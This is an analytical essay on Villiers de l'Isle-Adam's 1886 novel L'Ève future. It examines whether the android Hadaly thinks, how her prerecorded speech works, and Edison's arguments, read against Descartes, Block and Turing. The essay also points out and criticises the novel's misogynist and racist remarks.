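# Does Hadaly think? The artificial mind in Villiers de l'Isle-Adam's L'Ève future

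## The novel and the question it raises

*L'Ève future* (*The Future Eve* or *Tomorrow's Eve* in English) is an 1886 French novel by Auguste Villiers de l'Isle-Adam. In it, an inventor called Thomas Edison builds an artificial woman, Hadaly, for a friend who means to kill himself. She walks, sings, pours sherry and holds a conversation. Edison explains that her lungs are two golden phonographs, which play words recorded in advance. (The real Edison invented the phonograph, a machine for recording and replaying sound, in 1877.) Yet she replies to remarks that nobody could have foreseen, and a woman in a trance seems to influence what she says. Edison calls such a creature an *andréide*, which he defines in Book II, chapter 4 as a "human imitation". The English word is "android", which the book did much to spread.

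The novel's correct date is 1886, when the Paris publisher M. de Brunhoff brought it out as a book. Some reference works give 1880 because an incomplete version began appearing in newspapers that year. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the newspaper *Le Gaulois* ran fourteen instalments between 4 and 18 September 1880, under the title *L'Ève nouvelle* ("The New Eve"). A second paper, *L'Étoile française*, took the story up on 14 December 1880 and also left it unfinished. (The Encyclopedia dates the end of this run to February 1882; French scholars place the whole run in 1880 and 1881.) The first complete version appeared in the magazine *La Vie moderne* from 18 July 1885 to 27 March 1886.

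### An Edison out of legend

The real Edison was alive and famous when the book appeared, and Villiers defended making him a character in an "Avis au lecteur", a notice to the reader. He argues that the public has made a legend of the inventor and given him nicknames such as the sorcerer of Menlo Park, after the New Jersey site of his laboratory. A figure of legend, in his view, belongs to literature even while the man who inspired it is still living. He suggests that *Faust* would have been just as legitimate if Doctor Faust had been Goethe's contemporary. He therefore considers the Edison of the novel, with his house, his way of talking and his theories, "at least passably distinct from reality".

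Hadaly's maker is a legendary sorcerer who may do things no engineer could, so there is little point in checking her against the patents. The notice also calls the book a work of "metaphysical art", and the dedication reads "To dreamers, to mockers", so a given page may be solemn, a joke, or both.

Nearly everything the reader learns about Hadaly's inner workings comes from the novel's Edison, and his word does not settle the matter. In Book I, chapter 8, the narrator repeats a newspaper story that Edison once had two crowded trains driven at each other to test a device for stopping them. According to the story, his only comment was "Stupid bunglers!" after the drivers panicked and several hundred people died.

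### The plot

Lord Ewald, a rich English peer in his late twenties, once found Edison destitute on a road near Boston and saved his life with a handful of gold. He now visits Edison at Menlo Park to say goodbye. He is in love with Alicia Clary, a singer of about twenty whom he met at a railway station, and the love is killing him. Her body seems perfect to him, the living image of a marble Venus in the Louvre, but he cannot bear her mind. In Book I, chapter 17, he explains that she is silly rather than stupid, in a complacent and sensible way. She sings magnificently but thinks of singing as a regrettable trade. When he took her to see the statue, she cried "Look, me!" and then pointed out that she had her arms and looked more distinguished.

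Ewald's judgment of other people's minds is questionable. He first tells Alicia's history in his own words, which give her some dignity. Then he has to admit that this was a "translation", and he repeats what she actually said, which was mostly about money and respectability. In chapter 16 he describes how, early in the affair, he imagined that she was secretly a great wounded soul who pretended to be mediocre to find out whether a man deserved her. It took him a long time to accept that "this sphinx had no riddle". So before Hadaly appears, Ewald has already credited someone with a mind because of her face, and by his own account he was wrong. He may also be wrong when he finds Alicia empty, and at this stage the reader has only his account of her.

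Edison offers to copy Alicia's figure, voice, walk and scent, but not her mind. He needs twenty-one days. Ewald agrees to live that long but no longer, and Edison promises to hand him the pistol if the work fails. Hadaly already exists, though not yet in Alicia's shape. She is a veiled figure in silver armour who lives in a cavern deep under the laboratory. When Edison summons her in Book II, chapter 3 and tells her that the hour has come to live, she answers that she has no great wish to. After she leaves, Edison tells Ewald, "She is not a living being." He also warns Ewald against the experiment. When Ewald asks whether he would choose death or the experiment for himself, Edison says that he would blow his brains out.

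Ewald accepts anyway. Edison takes Hadaly apart to show him how she works, then persuades Alicia to pose by talking of a part in the theatre. Over the next weeks he copies her appearance and records her voice. Ewald meets the finished android in the garden, takes her for Alicia, and is won over. He sails for England with Hadaly in a coffin among the cargo because, as Edison has told him, she travels by sea only "in the manner of the dead". The ship sinks, Hadaly is lost with it, and Alicia dies too. Ewald survives, and in a last message he tells Edison that he mourns for Hadaly alone. His grief is plainly real, but it cannot show that there was anyone to grieve for, because he had been just as sincere about the soul he invented for Alicia.

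### Why Edison built her

Ewald asks Edison for his motive, and Edison answers in Book IV. He had a childhood friend, Edward Anderson, a prosperous manufacturer with a wife and two children. After a small quarrel at home, Anderson stayed out late in New York and fell in with a dancer, Evelyn Habal. In under three years he had spent all his own money, his family's, and what others had entrusted to him. Habal left him, and he killed himself. His widow, Mrs Anderson, becomes Edison's patient and helper, and takes the name Sowana in her trances.

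Edison then tracked the dancer down. He shows Ewald a moving picture of her in colour with sound, some years before the cinema existed. A pretty red-haired woman dances, and Ewald finds her charming. A second strip shows a nearly bald, toothless creature doing the same dance. Edison says it is the same woman without her wig, paint, padding and false teeth. He keeps these items in a drawer and holds them up one by one.

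This gives Edison his reason for making Hadaly, which he explains in Book IV, chapter 6. He argues that men are already ruining themselves for women who are largely artificial, and he speaks of some fifty-two or fifty-three thousand deaths a year in Europe and America, without giving a source. Since the passion is for an illusion in any case, he proposes supplying a harmless one: "Chimera for chimera, why not the Android herself?" He claims that one could then find a formula for love and save thousands of lives.

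Ewald objects that Anderson had come across a freak, and that one madman's love affair cannot establish a general law. He is right. Edison replies that Ewald himself had liked the first picture, but this shows only that make-up works. The argument also rests on a contempt for women that runs through the whole book. Even if Edison had proved his case, he would have shown only that men need a convincing substitute, one that cools low desires by its solemnity. A substitute can convince without thinking or feeling anything, so his stated purpose gives him no reason to put a mind in Hadaly.

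### "Who will take this soul out of this body?"

The bargain between the two men starts from one sentence. In Book I, chapter 18, Ewald loses his composure and cries out, "Ah! qui m'ôtera cette âme de ce corps!" ("Who will take this soul out of this body for me!"). It is a lament addressed to nobody, and it ends with an exclamation mark. In the next chapter, Edison repeats it with a question mark and answers "I will," treating the lament as a request he can fulfill.

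Ewald's order can be read in two ways. He may want Alicia's soul replaced by a better one. In the same outburst he describes how his eyes beg her to "be like the soul of your form", that is, to have the inner life her beauty suggests. Or he may want her soul removed and not replaced. He has just said that thought is Alicia's one misfortune, and that he could understand her if she did not think, as he understands the marble Venus. A little later he says he would like to look at her dead, if death did not spoil her features.

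Edison accepts both orders. In Book II, chapter 4, he promises to breathe in "another sort of soul" in place of the old one, perhaps one less conscious of itself. By chapter 9, Ewald is worried that Hadaly will have no soul. Edison acts surprised and asks whether that wasn't exactly what Ewald had asked for.

It is a good debating point, but Ewald had already shown which order he meant. In chapter 6, when the soulless copy first becomes a real prospect, he says that he would always feel "a little too alone" with an unconscious Eve. A man who wanted only a statue would not mind being alone with it. Ewald wants the company of someone who looks like Alicia but is not her. The question is then whether Edison can give him a conscious companion or only a copy of Alicia's body.

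### *Âme* and *conscience*

Ewald uses *âme*, the ordinary French word for soul, to mean something closer to a cast of mind than to the immortal part of a person. In Book I, chapter 13, he says that every living being has an indelible ground which gives all its ideas and impressions their colour and character, and he proposes to call this substrate the soul, "if you like". He can therefore hate Alicia's soul without denying that she has one.

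Villiers de L'Isle-Adam also plays on humbler senses of the word *âme* (soul). The *âme* of a violin is its sound post, a small wooden peg inside the body, and Ewald says in chapter 17 that Alicia has only that kind of soul. In Book III, chapter 4, Edison plays the song of a nightingale that died two months before and claims to have taken an impression of its *âme*, which here means a recording. When he lists Hadaly's parts at the start of Book V, he includes an inner regulating movement, "or, to put it better, 'the Soul'", with the term in quotation marks. Hadaly certainly has a soul in this mechanical sense, in which a clock has one too.

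The French word *conscience* means both consciousness and moral conscience, and Edison uses this ambiguity in Book II, chapters 9 and 10. Ewald asks whether Hadaly, having no soul, will have *conscience* of her own being, by which he means awareness. Edison answers that Ewald had wanted a copy of his friend without the *conscience* that seemed to afflict her. But Ewald had complained of her *âme*, her whole cast of mind, and had not objected to her being aware.

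Edison then changes the meaning of the word again. He asks whether lacking the *conscience* of a fashionable woman would be much of a loss, and now defines *conscience* as a gift of the Holy Spirit that first appears as a capacity for intellectual friendship. He says that in the ancient republics, a young man who had no friend at twenty counted as infamous and without *conscience*. He claims that women have never had such friendships, so Hadaly lacks very little. Edison is now talking about moral character and no longer about awareness. His claim about women is a slur, and even if it were true, it would not answer Ewald's question. Ewald protests only that Edison is hard on women, and he never gets an answer.

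### Four questions in one

Ewald asks about Hadaly's mind in several ways on the same evening, often together, and Edison tends to answer whichever version suits him. These are at least four different questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

In Book II, chapter 5, Ewald objects that Hadaly will be a doll without feeling or intelligence, and asks whether Edison means to give her an intelligence. Edison replies that he will give her not *an* intelligence but intelligence itself. Whatever he means by that, an observer can begin to test it from outside by seeing whether her replies fit what people say to her.

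It is harder to tell whether Hadaly is aware of herself. In chapter 6, Ewald asks, "Will she know who she is?" and then whether she will have any feeling of herself. Edison says "No doubt!" and adds that it depends on Ewald. Her own testimony would not help much, because a phonograph can play "I am aware" as easily as "good evening".

Another question is whether Hadaly has a soul. "One loves only an animate being," Ewald says in the same chapter, and the French *animé* has the same root as *âme*, "soul". Because *âme* has many meanings, the question has no single answer until one of them is chosen. In Ewald's own sense, the one that bears on his love, Hadaly would need a lasting character of her own that colours everything she thinks.

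The last question is whether anyone should treat her as a person. Ewald nearly asks this when he wonders whether they could still stop once the work is done. Edison tells him he can always destroy her, or drown her if he likes. Ewald replies that by then it will not seem the same. He feels this scruple before he has any idea whether she will have a mind.

Edison's conduct does not settle whether Hadaly thinks. He sends her out of the room because the story of Evelyn Habal is unfit for a young girl, and jokes that letting her go without her chemical food would be "more than a homicide", but he also plans to get her through the London customs in a crate. He is no more consistent about human beings. In Book IV, chapter 3, he declares that women like Evelyn Habal are closer to animals than to mankind, and that a man who sees in time what such a woman is doing to him may kill her without a trial.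 He attributes these women's apparent intelligence to pure animal instinct, like the skill of a bee or a beaver. Yet in the same chapter he calls Evelyn Habal a "conscious" intruder who deserves death for what she did. If clever conduct does not prove intelligence in a living woman, Hadaly's clever replies cannot prove it in her by Edison's own standard.

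## How Hadaly's conversation is recorded in advance

Edison explains that writers compose Hadaly's words, Alicia speaks them, and Hadaly replays them. He does not claim that Hadaly works out what to say. He gives the explanation briefly in Book II, chapter 9, and at length in the first two chapters of Book V, where Hadaly lies on a porphyry table in the cavern. He opens her armour by touching one of her rings and points out the parts with a crystal scalpel.

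### The four parts

Edison divides the android into four parts. The "living system" is innermost and includes balance, walk, voice, gesture, the senses, her future facial expressions and the regulating movement he calls "the Soul". A jointed metal armour, the "plastic mediator", holds this system in place. Artificial flesh covers the armour and reproduces the model's build, down to the relief of the veins. The skin comes last, with the complexion, hair, eyes, teeth and nails.

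The closest thing to this "Soul" in the description that follows is a single movement, powered by electric current, that synchronizes Hadaly's voice and gestures. Her conversation depends only on the living system, while the armour, flesh and skin affect how she looks and feels to the touch.

### From the writer's desk to Hadaly's lips

Writers compose Hadaly's lines. Edison says that he approached the greatest poets, metaphysicians and novelists of the century, whom he doesn't name, and that they sold him unpublished marvels for their weight in diamonds. Straight after mentioning them, he repeats his boast about giving her intelligence itself. The writers explain that boast, because the intelligence is theirs and they did their thinking before Hadaly speaks.

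Alicia will then perform the lines, believing that she is rehearsing for the stage, while the steel styluses pick up her voice from a distance without her knowledge. Edison says that she won't understand the scenes, which doesn't bother him because he wants only her accent, timbre and intonation. Each line therefore comes from a writer who understood it but will never speak to Ewald, and from Alicia, who will speak it without understanding it.

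The two golden phonographs sit at an angle in Hadaly's chest. Edison chose gold because it has a more feminine resonance and does not rust. The phonographs pass the engraved metal sheets to each other as printing presses pass sheets of paper. One ribbon of tinfoil can hold seven hours of speech, so three would hold the full stock of about twenty hours, which is everything Hadaly is meant to say. Chassay (2018), in *Allô, j'écoute?*, calls the phonographs her vital organ. Edison's wiring supports this description, because it runs from them through the point in the neck where a needle prick would stop a human being's breath.

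The cylinder of movements sits below the phonographs. It has metal studs like those on the turning drum of a barrel organ, which catch the teeth of a comb to sound the notes of a tune. Hadaly's comb grips the ends of all the wires that serve as her nerves, so the studs produce gestures, steps and expressions instead. The cylinder holds about seventy general movements. Edison considers this plenty, since he calculates that twenty-seven or twenty-eight already make a rare personality, and he finds women who gesticulate a lot unbearable. He can read the studs as a printer reads type backwards, and he will correct them against photographs of Alicia in motion.

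The same movement drives the phonographs and the cylinder, so Hadaly's lip movements and looks are synchronized with her words. This helps make her lifelike, but it also means that Edison has chosen the look she gives Ewald with each word before he knows what Ewald will say to her.

Parts of Hadaly react to what happens to her. Book V, chapter 5 describes how she keeps her balance. Tubes connect two platinum vessels in her hips, each half full of mercury. If she leans, mercury runs to the lower side, the heavier vessel slides down until it meets an electric current, and magnets force back just enough mercury to right her. Her dagger also discharges a bolt of electricity at any stranger who tries to kiss her. Edison describes no comparable mechanism for speech. As he presents them, the phonographs cannot take in what Ewald says and change what they play next.

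### Rings and pearls

The recorded scenes run for hours at a time, and Edison says that Ewald will not need to attend to Hadaly during them. In the silences between scenes, Ewald can direct her by touching her rings. If he takes her right hand, brushes the amethyst on the index finger and says "Come, Hadaly?", she will get up and come. The ruby on the middle finger makes her walk, and the turquoise on the ring finger makes her sit. Edison tells him to press the stone gently, with a little of his soul, as he would press Alicia's hand, but admits that only the illusion requires this.

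Each pearl of her necklace also has its own function. Touching one, for instance, directs her to the basket that holds her chemical tablets. A manuscript, which Edison calls a very clear book of spells, will teach Ewald "the customs of her character". Edison says this seriously and adds that it will come naturally with a little practice, since one has to get to know a woman. The passage almost certainly mocks lovers, but the mechanism is consistent. Hadaly responds to touch, and the words that go with the touch are for Ewald's benefit.

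### Ewald's objection

As soon as Edison has finished with the cylinder, Ewald objects that a scene requires someone to talk to. Edison answers that Ewald will be that person. Ewald asks how anyone can foresee what he will ask or reply. Edison says that Ewald is not putting the problem quite correctly, and Ewald realizes that he would have to learn his own part.

Edison's defence is that Ewald can vary his part as ingeniously as he likes, provided that the expected reply still fits. Edison thinks it easily will, because "everything can, absolutely, answer everything". He argues that human words are vague and elastic, and that once a subject has given the mind a certain colour and tone, any word can be made to suit it in some sense. Edison therefore need not predict Ewald's questions, because Ewald will shape them to suit Hadaly's existing replies.

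Edison's example is a single word, *déjà!* ("already!"), which Hadaly will say in Alicia's soft, grave voice, with her most beautiful look. He leaves Ewald to imagine the questions. If Ewald says, "It is midnight, I must leave you," then "Already!" expresses the regret of a woman who has not noticed the hours pass. If he says, "I am beginning to forget Alicia," the same word expresses surprise, with perhaps a hint of reproach. If he silently watches the first leaves fall in the park, it becomes a remark about autumn, and she seems to have read his thoughts. Edison does promise that her words will answer Ewald's silences. The recording is identical each time, and Ewald supplies the different meanings.

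But if Ewald asks which path leads back to the house, "Already!" is no use to him. The example shows only that a clever man can find many remarks to which a given line is a good reply, whereas "everything can answer everything" would require the line to be a good reply to whatever Ewald happens to say. The line works when he wants a mood from Hadaly. When he wants information, she can help him only if he already knows what she is going to say, in which case he has little need to ask.

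Edison seems to know that Hadaly's lines cannot answer just anybody, because he plans ways to keep other people from talking with her. In Book II, chapter 8, he advises Ewald to tell anyone who speaks to her on the journey that she is a foreigner and does not know the language. At Ewald's castle, the servants are never to address her, on the pretext that she has vowed to answer only him.

Ewald must also fit his replies into the recorded pauses. Edison mentions in passing that Ewald will only have to pay attention to "the time engraved between the words", but this is difficult. If a pause on the ribbon lasts ten seconds and Ewald talks for fifteen, Hadaly will talk over him. To judge the pauses he has to know the scene, and once he knows it, she can no longer surprise him. Her lines will often fail to fit what he says the first time, and will fit later only because he has learned what to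 say before them.

### Does anybody improvise?

Ewald calls this a comedy and refuses to play it for ever. Edison replies in Book V, chapter 2 that he is playing one already, since politeness forces him to hide his real thoughts from Alicia. This is a fair point. Edison then extends it to claim that nobody can be sincere, because nobody knows himself or is truly convinced of anything. Ewald calls the argument specious but doesn't refute it. Someone who hides his opinion of a person still listens to her and chooses what to hold back, while Hadaly does neither.

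Ewald objects again that never being able to improvise a simple, natural word must soon chill the best of intentions. "Improvise!" Edison cries, and asks whether anyone ever does anything but recite. People say the same prayers morning and evening, he argues, in words that others wrote for them. Every trade has its set of phrases, about a hundred at most, and a man repeats them until he dies.

Edison's proof is a barber of sixty who started work at eighteen. The barber greets each customer with a remark about the weather, and if the customer replies, they discuss it for five minutes. Edison says that this adds up to a little over fourteen years, about a quarter of the man's life, and that the rest is spent being born, moaning, growing, drinking, eating, sleeping and voting in an enlightened manner. But fourteen years is a third of a forty-two-year career, counting nights as well as days.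 The barber would have to discuss the weather for eight hours every day, in ninety-six consecutive conversations. With a more believable twenty customers a day, the total would be just under three years. The passage is partly a joke, but Edison's figure is about five times too high.

Edison's argument has a bigger problem than its arithmetic. He is right that most of what people say is second-hand, but they can still improvise by choosing freely among worn-out phrases. Even the barber has to look at the sky to know whether to say "fine weather" or "foul weather", whereas Hadaly's phonographs would play the same remark whatever the weather. The example of prayer doesn't help Edison either. A worshipper may mean the fixed words he recites, but unlike a reply in conversation, they don't have to fit a question he has just been asked.

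Edison's better argument is that if all talk is repetition, people may as well repeat the best. In his view, great writers have already expressed every passion more exactly than Ewald or Alicia ever will, and he sees no reason to speak worse merely to use one's own words. This is a good argument for reading, but as a defense of Hadaly it overlooks Ewald's wish for company. A speech recorded in advance cannot satisfy that wish, however well written, because it cannot respond to what he says.

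### The great monotonous hour

Ewald also expects to be bored by always hearing the same words with the same expression. If he listened for an hour a day, Hadaly's twenty hours of speech would start repeating after twenty days. He means to shut himself up with her in his castle, and if he lived another thirty years and kept listening at that rate, he would hear each hour more than five hundred times.

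Edison answers that lovers want exactly this, because novelty kills love. In his view, a couple have one perfect hour, around the first kiss, and go on loving only in the hope of getting it back, while every later hour shows them how the other person differs from the dream. He describes the android as that first hour held prisoner. He asks Ewald to imagine that his beloved offered to stay for ever in the hour he had found most beautiful. He then asks whether Ewald would call that play-acting, or miss the hours when she became so different that he wanted to die.

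It is the most moving speech in the chapter, and it describes something that people do feel. But the lover in the speech recovers an hour that he and the woman lived through, whereas hired authors write Hadaly's hours, and Alicia will have recited them to a machine for a part in a play. Edison also requires the lover to repeat his own words from that hour, though a few pages earlier he had promised Ewald that he could vary his side of the conversation as he pleased.

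Edison points out that a lover says the same two sacred words a thousand times and asks only to hear their echo. But the echo pleases him because his beloved might have kept silent. If she cannot do otherwise, he learns nothing about her from it. Edison's comparisons with a painting, a piece of music or a much-loved book are more convincing, since people do return to these for years and find new things in them. They support Hadaly as a work of art, but nobody expects a book to reply. Ewald nevertheless says, "I yield to your argument," and asks Edison to go on with the anatomy of "your beautiful dead woman".

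### Thorel's theory of conversation

Edison's defence of the recordings is weak as engineering, but Thorel (2025), in *Conversation à Menlo Park*, reads it as a theory of how conversation and poetry work. She compares the novel with notes on language that Villiers's friend, the poet Stéphane Mallarmé, made in 1869 and 1870. Mallarmé observed that words have several senses, since otherwise people would always understand one another, and he thought poets could use this. Thorel argues that Villiers takes the same view. In her reading, there is no God left to guarantee what words mean, so their sense depends on the listener, who finds it in the silences between words.

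Thorel aptly describes Hadaly as containing an anthology, whereas a speaker of a language has something more like a dictionary and can combine its words by rules of his own. (Thorel puts the recordings at seventy hours, but Edison's figure is about twenty. Seventy is roughly the number of movements on the cylinder.) Thorel illustrates the theory with Book V, chapter 6, where Edison has closed the armour and asks Hadaly whether she has come back to life. "Perhaps!" she says, and Ewald murmurs, "What a word!" Like "Already!", it would suit almost any question, and Ewald himself supplies the wonder he finds in it.

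Villiers had considered the idea for years. According to Thorel, an early plan for the story was a satire in which a Baron John Bull orders a talking doll that comes with "conversation menus", offering tender, idyllic or Spanish dialogues to lovers short of inspiration. She also cites his tale "L'Inconnue", whose heroine is deaf but can answer a man's declaration of love because she has heard it all before and knows every line in advance. This supports Edison's case better than his barber does, since a fixed reply will often fit if lovers' speeches hardly vary. But the deaf woman can still choose her answer, and she chooses to tell the man that he is reciting.

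Thorel's reading explains why the "Already!" passage is so persuasive despite its bad logic. Listeners do complete what they hear, but in an ordinary conversation both people do this, and in Edison's scheme only Ewald does. For Mallarmé, much of what is new in talk comes from the speaker's tone, and Hadaly's tone is as fixed as her words. Edison's scheme is closer to reading than to conversation, since a reader also brings an inert text to life and gets no reply.

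Voldřichová Beránková (2017) argues in *Les émotions comme signe d'humanité* that the finished android wins Ewald over more with tears and trembling than with anything she says. If so, the cylinder matters more to the illusion than the phonographs do. Edison would probably not object. He is proud of Hadaly's melancholy sighs, which he says were easy to imitate because actresses sell them by the dozen.

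### Descartes and Block

Edison's contemporaries already had an argument against talking machines from Descartes's *A Discourse on Method* (1637). Descartes allowed that a machine might utter words when touched in a particular place, and might even cry out that it was hurt. He denied that it could arrange its words to reply to whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest human being can. Hadaly, with her rings and ribbons, is the kind of machine Descartes thought possible, and Edison has arranged for Ewald to do the part of the work that she cannot. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) showed how stored replies could in principle meet Descartes's challenge. He imagines programmers listing every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party always talks sense, a list that is finite but unimaginably long. When a person types a remark, the machine finds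 the conversations that begin with it, picks one, and prints the next line. After each new remark it searches again, using the whole conversation so far. The machine would always reply sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking.

Block's verdict applies to Hadaly as Edison explains her, with poets in place of programmers. But she falls well short of Block's machine, partly because she has fewer stored lines but mainly because her next line is the same whatever Ewald says, whereas the machine uses the other person's words to select its reply. Block's store can be pictured as a tree that branches at every remark a person could make, and one of Hadaly's scenes as a single path through it, which Ewald has to follow. Even if one of her pearls let him choose the scene, nothing he said afterwards would change it.

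*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, disputes his reasoning and holds that the machine's verbal behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. The two approaches agree about Hadaly's recordings, since she has no mechanism inside her for choosing a reply, and anyone who asked her the way to the house would soon suspect this. Block also contrasts his machine with a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers because somebody at the other end hears the questions. The radio is a better model for the Hadaly whom Ewald has already met, since she has been answering him all evening, before Alicia has recorded a word, and the person at the other end seems to be Sowana in her trance.

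## Whether Hadaly has a mind, a soul or the standing of a person

Edison describes what Hadaly is several times in one evening, and his answers do not agree. In Book II, chapter 3, he says she is "not a living being". A minute later, in chapter 4, he says that this metal which walks, speaks, answers and obeys clothes *personne*, in the ordinary sense of the word. Here *personne* means "nobody", and Edison is assuring Ewald that there is no woman inside the armour. But the word is also French for "person", so he comes close to denying that Hadaly is one. He then calls her "a being of limbo, a possibility". Later in the chapter he promises her a soul, and a few lines after that he calls it imaginary. He says in chapter 5 that she will have Intelligence itself, in chapter 6 that she will undoubtedly be aware of herself, and in chapter 9 that she is "almost a creature".

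Some of these answers fit together. "Possibility" suits an android who has no face yet, and the grander promises concern the finished android. But "almost a creature" also describes the finished Hadaly, and it comes after those promises. When Ewald says sadly that she is still not a being, Edison falls back on Hegel, who he says showed that pure Being differs from pure Nothing only as a matter of opinion. He adds that Hadaly herself will settle in words whether she is a being, but hired writers supply her words, so the decision is left to them.

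In Book I, chapter 4, Sowana declares that Hadaly is a spirit, not a *conscience*, and that her own will and Edison's unite in this spirit. Sowana may well be the one speaking through Hadaly. Rosi (2000), in *Hadaly / Idéal / Idole*, sets out the relay that Edison describes late in the novel: he silently repeats Ewald's words, Sowana receives them in her trance, a spirit answers through her, and the reply travels along wires to Hadaly's armour. If so, a mind has been answering Ewald all evening, but it isn't Hadaly's, because she only transmits the replies. Edison doesn't mention the relay while he argues with Ewald, so his four arguments for the android can't rely on it.

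### Likeness

Edison argues that nobody will be able to tell the copy from the original. He gives his word on it three times in Book II, chapter 5, and boasts that he could deceive a mother's heart, let alone a lover's. He also assumes, without saying so, that whatever passes for a woman is as good as one. If both premises hold, Ewald would have no reason to prefer Alicia.

As proof, Edison offers a bet in chapter 6 involving Dark, the black greyhound that travels with Ewald. They will keep Dark away from both Ewald and Alicia for eight days, and then Hadaly, in Alicia's shape, will call the dog. Edison predicts that Dark will run to her joyfully, recognising her just by sniffing her clothes. He also predicts that if both women are there, Dark will bark at Alicia and obey only Hadaly. Edison says that the experiment has already succeeded and is an established fact of physiology, but he doesn't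 identify the dog or the android used.

If Hadaly fooled the dog, as Edison bets she will, that would show only that she smells right. A dressmaker's dummy in Alicia's clothes, with a phonograph inside, might do nearly as well. Edison reasons that a copy that fools the dog's keener senses will also fool a man's. But Alicia herself looks, sounds and smells like Alicia, and her company still makes Ewald want to die, so passing this test wouldn't show that Hadaly has what he finds missing in Alicia.

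Edison also undermines this argument. A few pages before the bet, he puts a drop of water under a microscope to show Ewald how little the eye can be trusted, and concludes that Hadaly will deceive him no more than Alicia does. But if the senses are that unreliable, their failure to detect a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

Edison's other argument from likeness is odder. He says the copy will be a thousand times more identical to Alicia than she is to herself, because a human body changes daily and replaces all its atoms about every seven years. If so, the matter of Alicia's body cannot be what makes her the same woman from one decade to the next. The novel's best candidate is what Ewald calls her soul, the lasting basis of her character, but this is the one part of her that Edison does not mean to copy.

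Ewald evidently cares about what lies behind a voice as well as how it sounds. In Book III, he calls the nightingale's voice the work of God, until Edison reveals that it is a recording. The sound has not changed, but Ewald's heart contracts, and Hadaly murmurs to him that God has withdrawn from the song.

### Parity

When Ewald asks whether Hadaly will know who and what she is, Edison asks whether we know so well who and what we are, and whether Ewald will demand more of the copy than God thought fit to grant the original. His argument is roughly that nobody denies human beings a mind because they do not know what they are, so Hadaly's ignorance of her own nature cannot count against her either.

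Edison's comparison with human ignorance is true but misses the point, because a man may have no idea what he is and still be aware of being puzzled by it. Ewald notices this and immediately asks instead whether Hadaly will have any feeling of herself. Edison then drops the comparison and replies that it depends on Ewald, which is a different argument. He has just dodged a similar question with a pun on "animate", which for a projectile means only to set it in motion. Asked whether he will animate Hadaly, given that the soul is the unknown, he says that one can animate a projectile with a speed of X, and X is the unknown too.

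Chapter 9 has a better version of this argument. Edison says that Hadaly's electrical mechanism is no more Hadaly than Alicia's skeleton is Alicia. One loves the whole, which a diagram of the parts would not reveal in either case. This is a good reply to Ewald's objection in Book V, chapter 2, that the android is a dead assemblage of substances unaware of their own cohesion, since the atoms of a human body are presumably unaware of theirs too. The argument shows that finding wires inside Hadaly does not prove that she has no mind, but it gives no reason to think that she has one.

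Alan Turing made the classic form of the parity argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). To the objection that no machine thinks unless it also feels, he replied that, taken strictly, this view would let someone be sure a machine thinks only by being that machine. By the same rule, nobody could be sure that other people think. Turing said that people avoid this difficulty by a polite convention that everyone thinks.

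Edison would like this courtesy for Hadaly, but Turing proposed extending it to machines that could respond well to whatever they were asked, for instance by defending the choice of a word in a sonnet when an examiner suggests another. Hadaly cannot do this because her lines are fixed in advance.

### Projection

Edison's most serious argument is that the being Ewald loves in Alicia does not exist in her, and that Ewald knows it. Edison says Ewald creates this being out of his own desire and sees his own soul doubled in Alicia. Ewald could do the same for any figure with Alicia's beauty, so Edison urges him to do it for Hadaly: "Suggest your own being to her!" If Ewald affirms her existence with a little living faith, Edison says, she will come alive for him.

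This is a convincing account of Ewald's love. He has already invented a great wounded soul for Alicia, and he calls the reasoning specious but profound. The weak point is the phrase "for him", because a mind that the lover lends to the beloved is still the lover's, and lending it does not create a second person. Ewald raises this objection when he complains that he would feel too alone with an unconscious Eve. Edison answers that Ewald will be less alone than with Alicia, and that any loneliness will be his own fault, since a man who wants such a thing must feel himself altogether a god.

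Ewald objects again in Book V, chapter 2. He says he will not be able to forget that Hadaly is impersonal, and asks, "How can one love zero?" Edison asks what it matters, if Ewald is the one placed before the zero. He presumably means that a one followed by a zero makes ten, so Hadaly, though nothing in herself, would make Ewald greater. In answering this way, Edison concedes that Hadaly is a zero.

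Edison concedes as much elsewhere. In Book II, chapter 10, he compares love to the balance between a magnet and an electric current, and suggests that *conscience* may be necessary at only one of the two poles. "So you will suffice," he tells Ewald. In Book V, chapter 1, he promises that Hadaly's *conscience* will never contradict Ewald's and will become whatever "semblance of soul" his melancholy prefers. With Alicia, Ewald always waits for one word and hears another, which her "judicious nature" dictates to her. Edison means this as a sneer, but it is the best evidence in the book that Alicia has a mind. She disappoints Ewald, and his projection fails, because her answers are her own. Edison expects projection to succeed with Hadaly because nobody will be there to resist it.

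Rosi sees the novel's originality in this conflict. Edison finds only her lover's reflection in Hadaly, whereas Ewald accepts the bargain because he vaguely hopes for a real miracle, a being truly other than himself. Ewald does waver, and before he and Edison set off for the cavern he says that he finds her nothingness congenial. But if he wanted only his reflection, he would have no reason to keep asking what she feels.

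Edison admits that he would sooner shoot himself than try the android. This shows how little he trusts his own consolations, though it isn't evidence about Hadaly's mind. He later names madness and God as the two dangers Ewald will face in his castle, and a man who spends his life talking to his own projections certainly risks madness.

*A Disembodied Voice, Yet the Voice of a Human Soul* (2024), a chapter in a book on Victorian automata, connects Hadaly with current attempts to understand autonomous artificial entities. It describes her as artificial but also relational, and entangled in cultural norms about what is human. "Relational" fits Edison's scheme well, though Ewald has to supply much of the relation.

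### Levelling

Edison's remaining argument lowers the standard Hadaly has to meet. In Book IV, chapter 6, he says that women of Evelyn Habal's kind are already largely artificial, and that every woman who ruins a man has something of the android about her. In Book II, chapter 10, he says that Hadaly loses little by lacking a *conscience* like Alicia's. By this reasoning, an android who is artificial and has no *conscience* lacks nothing that such women have.

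Neither premise holds. Evelyn Habal's wig and false teeth were artificial, but she was not, and wearing artificial parts does not make anyone unconscious. The claim about *conscience* makes the familiar shift from awareness to moral character. Even if both premises were true, the comparison would not show that Hadaly has a mind. If Alicia has no mind, then Hadaly, as her equal, has none either, and if Alicia has one, Edison still has to show that Hadaly does too.

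Edison also has to exempt many women from his argument. In Book II, chapter 11, he pays his respects to devoted wives, mothers, martyrs, heroines and women who tend the poor, then says that they have no place in his laboratory or in the question. In the same speech he excludes African, Polynesian, Turkish, Chinese and Native American women because, he says, men like himself and Ewald could not seriously choose them as wives. He says that only women of his own "initiating race" matter here. His argument about "woman" therefore covers only those white women whom he considers for sale or open to conquest.

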